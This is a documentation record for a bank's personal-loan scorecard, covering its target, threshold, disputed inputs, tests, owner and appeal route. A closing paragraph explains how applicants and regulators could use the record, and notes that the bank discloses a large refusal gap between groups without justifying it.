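| Purpose | Decide on personal loans up to £10,000. Legal team confirmed the basis for using each item. Not for setting interest rates. |
| Target | Default within two years. We rejected profit because late fees would count in a borrower's favour. |
| Disputed item | New job. The board kept it by five votes to three and will review it once we have data on carers. |
| Threshold | 20% risk, because a default costs us four times what a repaid loan earns. This ignores borrowers' own gains and losses. |
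| Rejected alternatives | Caseworkers alone: less consistent on 400 test files. Black box: slightly more accurate, but staff could not check its reasons. |
| Tests | Predicted defaults 8.1%, actual 8.4%. Estimated share of good borrowers refused: group A 16%, group B 43%. |
| Owner | R. Mehta, head of personal lending, who must suspend the card if actual defaults exceed predictions by two points. |
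| Appeal | Within 60 days, to a reviewer who was not involved and can overrule the score. |

An applicant could do more with this record than with the scorecard alone. If she had been caring for her father, she could ask when the bank will finish collecting data on carers, and a reviewer could overrule her score in the meantime. A regulator would probably start with the 43%. The record gives no reason for accepting such a large difference between the groups and no plan for reducing it, so the bank has disclosed the problem without justifying it.
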